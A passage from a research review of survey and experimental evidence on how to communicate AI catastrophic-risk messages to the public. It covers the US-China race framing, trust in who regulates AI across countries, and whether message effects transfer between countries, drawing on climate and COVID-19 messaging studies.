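| Risks of the race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking |

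Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people agreed weakly with both military investment and cooperation. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment but did not significantly raise agreement with cooperation. GovAI reports the reduction as 27% but does not say what it is a percentage of. The survey scored answers to similar questions from −2 to 2, so the figure may mean 0.27 points, or about 7% of the scale. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, the 2,000 participants were equally likely to join any group, so about 500 people read each article. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.27 points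 between groups of that size.

The nationalist article may have had no effect because everyone, including the control group, had already read about the race. The experiment therefore measured what each argument added to the idea of a race, but not the effect of the idea itself. Hawking's article warned of the same war as Musk's but had no effect, perhaps because Americans found Musk more convincing or because the appeal to humanity weakened the warning. The articles differed in both speaker and text, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

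GovAI concludes that campaigners need to explain the trade-off between an arms build-up and cooperation. Readers of the Musk article seemed slightly more aware of this trade-off. The correlation between support for a build-up and support for cooperation was −0.12 among them and −0.06 in the control group (*Appendix C*), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

### Wanting to lead and choosing caution

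More recent polls seem to disagree about how much Americans care about winning the AI race. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, reports a survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. In it, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public appears to see winning the race as a top national priority.

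A year later, a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters found that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might mean losing the lead to China, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with that risk. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important.

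The gap between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% comes mostly from which answers each figure includes. Adding the people who told Pew that leadership was somewhat important raises its figure to 77%.

The RAND and Change Research results are also compatible, because RAND asked people to rate a goal and Change Research asked them to choose between two. Suppose a voter rates American leadership 8 out of 10 and protection from dangerous AI 9. RAND would count her among those who find leadership important, and Change Research would count her among those who put rules first. Many voters seem to think this way. In a March 2025 survey, Change Research found majorities both for keeping America's lead and for stricter rules that made American companies less competitive. In 2023 polls that Corvino and Li cite, 59% of Americans supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare, and 71% disapproved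 of selling high-performance chips to China.

But the trade-off question has two weaknesses. Voters had to accept only that America might lose its lead, and many don't believe it has one. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead gives up little by choosing stricter rules. Swartz also publishes no percentages, so the majority may be narrow.

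Other American polls have had similar results. TIME reported an earlier one in which a large majority of voters doubted that the country should race ahead without regulation to compete with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) describes another, but a coalition of artists who want limits on AI paid for it. A campaigner can use these results to answer a politician who claims that voters want to win no matter what, but they don't show how voters would respond after hearing the politician's case.

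Politicians may have other reasons to talk about China. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the policy researcher Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

### What fear of China goes with

A campaigner could also use the word to argue that only a safe AI industry can beat China's, but she might then lose support for a treaty. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked RAND's respondents whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who named someone, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

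People who feared Chinese leadership leaned towards American control. By the published coefficients, someone who rated this concern at 10 would have about 2.5 times the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership, compared with someone who rated it at 5 but had the same age, sex, income and other answers. The same difference in how much they valued American leadership would multiply those odds by only about 1.4. With other factors held equal, people who thought it more important to monitor the most capable AI leaned towards the multinational partnership.

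These are correlations, so they don't prove that talking about the Chinese threat turns people against international control. But they are a reason to test whether it does before building a campaign on that threat. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI were no more or less worried about China leading in AI, and suggests that this worry comes from broader attitudes to China. If so, explaining the technology better won't reduce it.

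### The argument as it looks from China

In China the rival is the United States, and a call to slow down may sound like a request to let the Americans win. American warnings can also seem self-serving. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and makes its companies indispensable partners in controlling them (Dong (2025), *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, also published in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, as *AI's greatest risk*). China prefers to call AI safety a "global public good".

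A campaigner in China who quotes the heads of American AI companies would confirm this suspicion. She would do better to quote Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who have given similar warnings.

She could also criticise the idea of a race. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) calls it misleading because supply chains, researchers and open-source projects cross borders. CISS also thinks the idea creates incentives that conflict with safety. But a university institute's view is not necessarily the public's or the government's. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says the Chinese state treats AI as a strategic capability in its competition with other powers, and warns against taking public acceptance of AI there at face value.

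Surveys suggest that Chinese people may see a need to cooperate with a country they don't trust. Among the elite students Corvino and Li surveyed in 2024, 60.7% disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.7% agreed. The Chinese government also takes the majority's position, which is a further reason to wonder how candid the students were. Xiaojun Li ran parallel surveys in both countries for *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2026) and found that, on AI governance, each public trusted its own government most and the other country's government least.

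If both findings are right, campaigners in either country should probably ask for an agreement with inspections, which people can support without trusting the other side. Li instead suggests emphasizing shared benefits and collaboration, because people who saw AI as beneficial and supported cooperation had more trust even in the rival country. This link is also a correlation, and such people may be more trusting in general. Neither survey shows how a message about the American threat would affect Chinese support for safety rules.

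### Countries that build no leading models

Brazil and Australia don't lead in AI, so a politician there can't claim that a safety law would lose the country its lead, but he can claim that it would make businesses slower to use AI. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar argument. It contrasts China's central data administration with Australia's several regulators, and claims that treating AI as a safety issue makes policy unclear and slows coordination. A campaigner against catastrophic risk can answer this fairly easily, because rules for the few companies that train the most powerful models needn't burden an Australian hospital that uses AI to read scans.

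People in these countries still have views on who is winning the AI race. In Public First's 2026 poll of 15 countries, respondents in 11 put China ahead of the United States. The Next Web reports a clear majority in each of the 11, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share as "at least 40%" in Canada, Britain and France, which may not be a majority.

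Leading in AI has not earned the United States or China widespread trust to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China. In much of Europe, a campaigner could therefore say that two foreign powers are taking risks with everyone's future, and ask her own government to press them for a treaty. This message would probably make less sense in Kenya and Nigeria, where most people trust both powers to regulate AI.

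### Six speakers on a Chinese social network

Meijuan Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes an online experiment that varied the speaker, conducted with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. Each participant looked for 40 seconds at an invented post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Some posts described a "visible" risk and others an "invisible" one. Each was attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or AI itself.

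Before and after reading, participants rated their trust in AI and in science. They also rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI. Zhang has published the raw answers but has not yet published the results alongside them.

Combining two kinds of risk with six sources gives 12 groups of about 53 people each. The table shows the smallest difference on a 7-point scale that groups of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming answers typically vary by about 1.3 points.

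| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources describing the same kind of risk | 53 | 0.7 points |
| Two sources, with both kinds of risk combined | 106 | 0.5 points |
| Visible and invisible risks, with all sources combined | 318 | 0.3 points |
| Whether the gap between two sources depends on the kind of risk | 53 in each of four groups | 1.0 point |

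The experiment could therefore detect a large credibility gap between scientists and AI companies, but it couldn't reliably rank all six sources. Six sources also make 15 pairs, so without adjusting for multiple comparisons, the chance of finding at least one significant gap would be over one in three even if all six were equally credible.

Zhang can compare trust in AI more precisely by adjusting for each person's earlier answers. But every group saw a post about a risk, so Zhang can't compare a warning with no warning. And a speaker who lowers people's trust in AI doesn't necessarily make them want it regulated.

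### Statements that scientists agree

A campaigner can also cite a whole profession instead of one speaker. According to the "gateway belief model", when people learn that scientists agree on something, they first revise their estimate of how many agree, and then their own beliefs and their support for policies. Researchers developed the model largely for climate change. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies it to AI in two preregistered experiments. The study comes from researchers at American universities, but the abstract does not give the participants' country.

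The messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, but only indirectly. They made people think that more scientists agreed, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Indirect effects are weaker evidence than they sound, because people were randomly assigned to read about the consensus but not to become hopeful.

The outcome measured was support for AI research, so the result is at least as useful to people who promote AI as to those who warn about it. To use the method for a warning, a campaigner would need a claim on which AI researchers agree. Their estimates of the chance of extinction vary too widely for this, and expert estimates were the least effective argument that AI Impacts tested on Americans. Agreement that the most powerful systems need independent testing might work better, if a survey of researchers confirmed it.

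Hope mattered more when people thought scientists could work together effectively. A speaker who reports a consensus might therefore add an example of scientists from several countries cooperating on AI safety.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center asked people whether they trusted four authorities to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the percentage who had some or a lot of trust in each.

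| Country | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Britain | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
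| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

A national official seems a natural choice of speaker in India, while in Greece an EU official would start with more trust than a Greek one. Nigerians trust all three foreign powers more than their own country. An American official would start at a disadvantage in Germany but not in South Korea.

Pew asked about trust in each power to regulate AI, not trust in its warnings. But that trust closely followed people's general opinion of the power. In Poland, for example, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. The figures may therefore partly measure how much people like each power. That would probably affect how they respond to warnings from its officials, but it is less clear whether the same is true of its scientists.

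High trust in the government can also weaken a warning, because people in India, like those in China, may assume that the government is already dealing with the danger. An official could persuade them otherwise by admitting that the current rules are inadequate, but few officials want to criticize their own work.

The people who worry most about AI also tend to trust officials least. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in 19 of 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited group and 16% of the concerned group had this trust. An official may therefore be a good choice for reaching optimists, but campaigners trying to mobilise people who are already worried would probably do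 better with a speaker from outside government.

University researchers are one possible choice of speaker. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Americans had as much confidence in them as in the US military to develop AI in the public interest (both scored 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 3), and less in technology companies (1.44). A retired general might therefore reach Americans who ignore professors. The survey predates ChatGPT, though, so opinions of all three groups may have changed.

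Different audiences within a country may need different speakers too. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to do so, compared with 78% of those who didn't. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

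Some of these choices will go out of date at the next election. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party trust their country to regulate AI more than other people do. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted their country to do this in March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. While Trump is president, a federal official is probably a better speaker for Republicans than for Democrats, and the reverse may be true under a Democrat.

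## Whether a message tested in the United States works elsewhere

Most people who have taken part in tests of messages about AI are American. Translating the message that did best with Americans would be cheap for a campaigner in Brazil or Germany and may well work, but the American tests rest on several assumptions about politics and business that aren't true everywhere.

### What American tests take for granted

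American researchers usually look for a message that appeals to both main parties. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by political ideology, Trippenbach and colleagues weighted their MaxDiff by presidential vote, and Engagious held separate focus groups for conservatives and liberals. This makes sense in a country where two parties hold nearly all the seats. In Germany or the Netherlands, several parties have to form a coalition, so a message that does equally well on the left and the right can still fail with supporters of a small party whose votes the government needs. In China, a campaigner has no second party to win over and has to worry more that officials will take her message as criticism.

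Seeking bipartisan support also affects a message's wording. An American campaigner may avoid calling for "more regulation" because conservatives dislike the phrase. A British campaigner who did the same might needlessly give up a demand that is popular in Britain.

American messages often blame technology companies, an approach that works best if the audience already distrusts those companies. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting firms make the rules for AI. A Brazilian who admires these companies might reject the accusation, or need evidence that an American campaigner could leave out.

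Many American campaigns ask people to write to their member of Congress. Dutch voters have no local member of parliament to write to, because the whole country votes as one constituency. In China, organising people to pressure the authorities can be dangerous. If fewer people there said they were willing to act, a researcher couldn't tell whether the message had failed or the action was too risky.

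Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so Congress could make them test a model before they finish training it. Kenya's parliament could set conditions for selling the model in Kenya, but it has little power over what happens in a laboratory in California. In Kenya, the message "tell your government to stop these companies" would have to become "tell your government to push for a treaty", which is less direct and may persuade fewer people.

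### Predicting an effect from the mix of people

Transportability is the question of whether an effect found in one population can be used to predict the effect in another, and under what assumptions. The simplest method divides people into types and adds up the expected effects:

effect abroad = sum over all types of (effect on that type × that type's share of the population abroad)

Suppose an American experiment finds that a message raises support for a law by 8 points among people who distrust technology companies and by 1 point among people who trust them. The table shows the predicted effect in two invented countries.

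| | Effect on this type | Share in country E | Contribution | Share in country F | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful | 8 points | 70% | 5.6 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Trusting | 1 point | 30% | 0.3 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Whole country | | | 5.9 points | | 2.4 points |

The message would have more than twice the effect in E, although each type of person responds in the same way in both countries.

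To use this method, a campaigner needs an American experiment large enough to measure the message's effect on each type of person, and a survey of how common each type is in her own country. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) describes the same requirements for software engineering. The campaigner only needs to account for characteristics that both change the effect and differ between the people tested and the people she wants to reach. If left-handed people are rarer in her country, for instance, she can ignore that difference, because handedness presumably doesn't change the effect.

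The survey of her own country doesn't have to be very accurate. If the survey put the share of distrustful people in country F at 20% and the true share was 35%, correcting the error would raise the predicted effect only from 2.4 points to about 3.5.

The assumption that each type responds alike in both countries matters more. Suppose two thirds of distrustful Americans became distrustful by following news about AI, and the message moves them by 11 points. The other third distrust all big business, and the message moves them by 2 points, so the average is 8. If the proportions are reversed in country E, the average among distrustful people there is only 5, and the effect on the whole country is 3.8 points instead of 5.9. A survey that measured only trust in technology companies would not reveal this difference. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) shows more formally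 that a single unmeasured influence of this kind can make a prediction impossible.

The assumption can also fail because countries have different institutions. A distrustful American may support a law because she thinks Congress could pass it and the courts would enforce it, while someone equally distrustful in a country with weak courts may see no point in it. Reweighting the American results can't correct for this, because everyone in the experiment lived under the same institutions.

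Some types of people, such as those who have heard nothing about AI, may be almost absent from the American data. In the median middle-income country in Pew's 2026 survey, they made up 28% of people. If a message's effect on them could be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, they alone could add between 0 and 2.8 points to the national effect.

A prediction may also be accurate for one outcome but not another. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* describes a school intervention in two Indian cities that had similar effects on mathematics scores but a weaker effect on language in Mumbai than in Vadodara. A warning about AI could likewise raise worry by the same amount in two countries but raise support for a law in only one.

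Even within one country, adjusting for people's characteristics doesn't always make it possible to predict results in one place from results in another. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) mentions a study by the economist Hunt Allcott of 111 American energy-saving programmes. He found that predictions from the first ten sites considerably overstated the effect at later ones, even though they used detailed data on households. One reason was that utilities in environmentally minded areas had adopted the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly. Campaigners may likewise overestimate the effect of messages about AI if they test them where the public is already worried.

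### When the mix of people doesn't matter

The type of person may matter less than the example suggests. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) examines 27 American survey experiments, most of them about social and political attitudes. Researchers had run each one on a nationally representative sample and again on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for money. The people on Mechanical Turk were quite unlike the American population, but the average effects were similar.

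To find out why, Coppock and colleagues calculated the effects separately for 16 groups, such as women, conservatives and people over 60, and compared the two versions of each experiment. The effect on a group differed significantly between versions in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). That is about three times what chance alone would produce, but no group responded significantly in opposite directions in the two versions.

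They concluded that the versions mostly agreed because different groups responded to a message in much the same way. If a message moves both distrustful and trusting people by 5 points, it moves the average in every country by 5 points, whatever the mix of the two groups.

This is good news for campaigners, but the evidence has gaps. Everyone in these experiments lived in the United States. The experiments compared groups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, but not by trust in companies or knowledge of a technology, which may matter more for AI. Many of the groups were small, so real differences between them could have gone unnoticed. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explains that the analyses used 69,599 observations, not the 101,745 responses mentioned in the abstract, though this doesn't change the conclusions.

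In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (2024), Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues repeated four well-known international relations experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The results generalised well, again probably because the effects didn't vary much. These findings are more useful to a campaigner in Lagos or Tokyo than studies done only in the United States, but they are weak evidence about China because all seven countries are democracies.

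### How many people a comparison needs

Similar results in two countries are weak evidence that a message works equally well in both, because differences between effects are very hard to detect. With support near 50% and 500 people in each group, each group's percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Comparing the effects in two countries takes four such groups, one with the message and one without it in each country, so the standard error of the difference is twice as large, about 4.5 points.

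Researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is about 2.8 times the standard error. The table shows what an 80% chance requires.

| Real difference between the two effects | People in each group | Total in both countries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8,700 | 35,000 |
| 3.5 points (countries E and F) | 6,400 | 26,000 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 13,000 |
| 10 points | 800 | 3,100 |

With 500 people in each group, researchers would have about a 10% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two countries in a message's effect. If they did detect it, they would overestimate it, because an estimate has to reach almost 9 points to be statistically significant. Readers should therefore be suspicious of a report that a message works much better in one country than another if the samples were small.

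Researchers can use fewer participants if they ask about people's views both before and after the message. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the experiment needs only about half as many people. But the earlier question may show people what the study is about and affect how they respond to the message.

A campaigner can avoid most of this expense if she only needs to know whether a message works in South Korea, not whether it works better there than in the United States. Detecting an 8-point effect in South Korea would take about 600 people in each of two groups, and detecting a 3-point effect would take about 4,400 in each.

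Researchers can better learn how well messages carry over in general by testing the same ones in many countries. *From Local to Global* (2019), a study of how having more children affects parents, suggests measuring how well findings carry over by the error in predictions for a new population. It warns that with only a few studies in similar places, the question is "mostly a matter of theoretical speculation". Research on AI messages is roughly in that position, but researchers have tested messages about climate change and COVID-19 in dozens of countries.

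### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report the largest of these experiments, which included 59,440 people and ran from July 2022 to July 2023. They randomly assigned people to one of 11 interventions or to a comparison group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Some interventions were short texts, such as a statement that 99% of climate scientists agree. Others were tasks, such as writing a letter for a child to read in 2055.

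The researchers measured belief in climate change and support for climate policies, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked whether people would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. People could also have up to eight real trees planted by doing a tedious task, picking out certain numbers from a page of 60.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
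| Belief | Reading about recent disasters nearby and describing how climate change will affect one's community | +2.3 points |
| Policy support | Writing the letter to a child | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share | Reading frightening facts about climate change | +12.1 points |
| Trees planted | None | No increase |

The frightening text is the closest to a warning of catastrophe. It increased sharing much more than anything else did, but it reduced the number of trees people planted and lowered support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change. A campaigner who judged a warning about AI by how often people shared it could easily choose one that puts doubters off.

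The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, five of the 11 seemed to increase tree planting, though some others still seemed to reduce it.

The most important finding for campaigners outside the United States is that the best interventions had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than in the world as a whole. This may be partly because the researchers, choosing among 36 proposals from experts, favoured those with large effects in earlier studies, most of which were done in the West. American campaigners do something similar when they test many messages at home and recommend the most effective one to groups abroad. That message will probably do worse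 there, partly because it was chosen for its effect on Americans and partly because the top result in any test is usually partly due to chance.

Teams in each country also translated the texts, replaced American disasters with local ones and changed "the American way of life" to fit the country. One intervention described clean energy as the national solution to the climate crisis and showed a person holding the country's flag. A flag probably means something different to many Germans than to Americans, so even a careful adaptation may not convey the same message.

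The experiment is much less useful for choosing a message for a particular country. Vlasceanu and colleagues offer an online tool for this, and report that the message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But the Romanian sample had only 411 people split among 12 groups, about 34 in each. If answers typically vary by 20 points, the margin of error is between 9 and 10 points for the Romanian effect and nearly 6 for the Canadian one, so both results could easily be due to chance. With 11 interventions and 63 countries, there are 693 such effects for each outcome, and about 35 of them would look significant even if no intervention did anything.

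### The climate consensus in 27 countries

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested a much simpler message on 10,527 people in the summer of 2023. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read the same sentence and also that 88% agree it is a crisis. A comparison group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

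The researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individual answers typically vary. A *d* of 0.25 would put the average person who saw the message ahead of about 60% of the comparison group. The 97% message had an effect of 0.47 on people's estimates of how many scientists agree. Its effect was only 0.06 on belief in climate change, 0.10 on belief that people cause it and 0.05 on worry, with no clear effect on support for public action. Adding the sentence about a crisis made no difference to worry, support for action or belief that climate change is a crisis.

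These effects are close to those from earlier research, which came mostly from the United States, so this message seems to carry over to other countries better than the ones in the 63-country experiment. This may be because it takes a few seconds to read and mentions nothing specific to one country.

The message changed estimates of the consensus more among people with little trust in climate scientists, mainly because their estimates had been further from the truth. Većkalov and colleagues had expected the opposite. The result is encouraging for anyone who has to warn a sceptical public, but correcting an estimate is easier than changing a view about policy. Trusting climate scientists is also different from trusting AI researchers, some of whom work for the companies they warn about.

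The samples limit what the study can show about countries. The researchers recruited mostly through social media and personal networks, and 68% of the participants had a degree. The number of participants ranged from 634 in Germany to nine in Lebanon. The researchers looked at whether the message worked better in collectivistic cultures, or in those that defer more to authority. They found no convincing evidence either way and say they had too little data to settle the question.

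### Gains and losses in 84 countries

Between April and September 2020, Dorison, Coles and colleagues gave 15,929 people in 84 countries the same four pieces of COVID-19 health advice, such as wearing a mask, and varied only the wording (*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits*, 2022). Half read what they could gain by following the advice ("you can protect yourself and others") and half read what they could lose by not following it ("you can endanger yourself and others"). The survey was available in 48 languages.

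The loss wording raised anxiety from 2.30 to 2.58 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.25). It barely affected people's intentions to follow the advice, their views on policy or whether they wanted more information. Intentions had little room to rise because they already averaged 6.5 out of 7, but views on policy had more room to change.

Everyone read the same advice, so the experiment compares two wordings and doesn't measure the effect of the advice itself. Campaigners can still learn from it that a more frightening wording may make people in many countries more anxious without making them more willing to act.

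### How much the effects varied

Većkalov et al. and Dorison et al. describe most of their effects as consistent across countries. Both teams estimated how much the true effects vary between countries, after allowing for chance. The table uses those estimates to show the range that should contain the effects in about 95% of countries, if the effects follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Average effect (*d*) | Spread (standard deviation) | Range for most countries |
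|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.09 to 0.19 |
| Anxiety from the loss wording | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| Intention to follow COVID-19 advice | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.17 |

The consensus message almost certainly improved people's estimates of the consensus in every country, and the loss wording probably raised anxiety in nearly all of them. For the smaller effects, even a small spread across countries is as large as the effect itself, so the same message could leave worry unchanged in one country and raise it by three times the average in another.

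The ranges may be too wide. The main analysis by Većkalov and colleagues favoured no variation between countries in the messages' effects on belief or worry. But the estimates of the spread are very uncertain, and for worry it could be as high as 0.21. We can be fairly confident that these messages didn't have large effects in some countries and large opposite effects in others, but a small effect found in the United States may not appear in Poland.

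### How far climate change and COVID-19 resemble AI

Like AI, climate change is a slow, global danger that one country can't remove alone, and both subjects involve scientists, large companies and costly rules. But people have heard about climate change for decades. In the 63-country experiment, belief in it averaged 86 out of 100 and varied little between countries. Many people have no settled view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a message may sway them more easily than it would on climate change.

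The American evidence gives some sign that messages change beliefs about AI more than beliefs about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction raised the average rating of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation of the answers is about 1.2 points, that is a *d* of 0.23, at least twice the effect of the consensus message on any belief about climate change. When people start with weaker opinions, the effects may also vary more between countries, because what people have already heard about AI varies so much. The experiment on jobs in the United States, Germany and Italy is consistent with this, since the warning had a much larger effect on Italians than on Germans.

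The consensus message "97% of climate scientists agree" has no obvious equivalent for AI, and a claim on which AI researchers do agree wouldn't necessarily work as well across countries.

COVID-19 is a worse comparison. By the summer of 2020 nearly everyone knew about the disease, and many people had caught it or knew someone who had. Governments had already told people what to do, and following the advice was mostly up to the individual, but people can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe by staying at home. The result on anxiety is still relevant because it concerns how people respond to threatening words, which may depend less on the subject.

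In the 27-country experiment, as in Menon and Zhang's American experiment on jobs, messages changed what people believed or felt without clearly raising support for policies or public action. In the 63-country experiment, however, the letter to a child raised policy support slightly more than any intervention raised belief. An American message that raises concern abroad may therefore not raise support for a law, so campaigners should measure both concern and support.

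National rivalry is the biggest difference between AI and the other two subjects, climate change and COVID-19. Few people thought COVID-19 infections would give their country an advantage, but a call to slow down AI can sound like a safety measure in one country and like surrender to a rival in another. None of the experiments on climate change or COVID-19 tested a message whose meaning could change between countries in this way.
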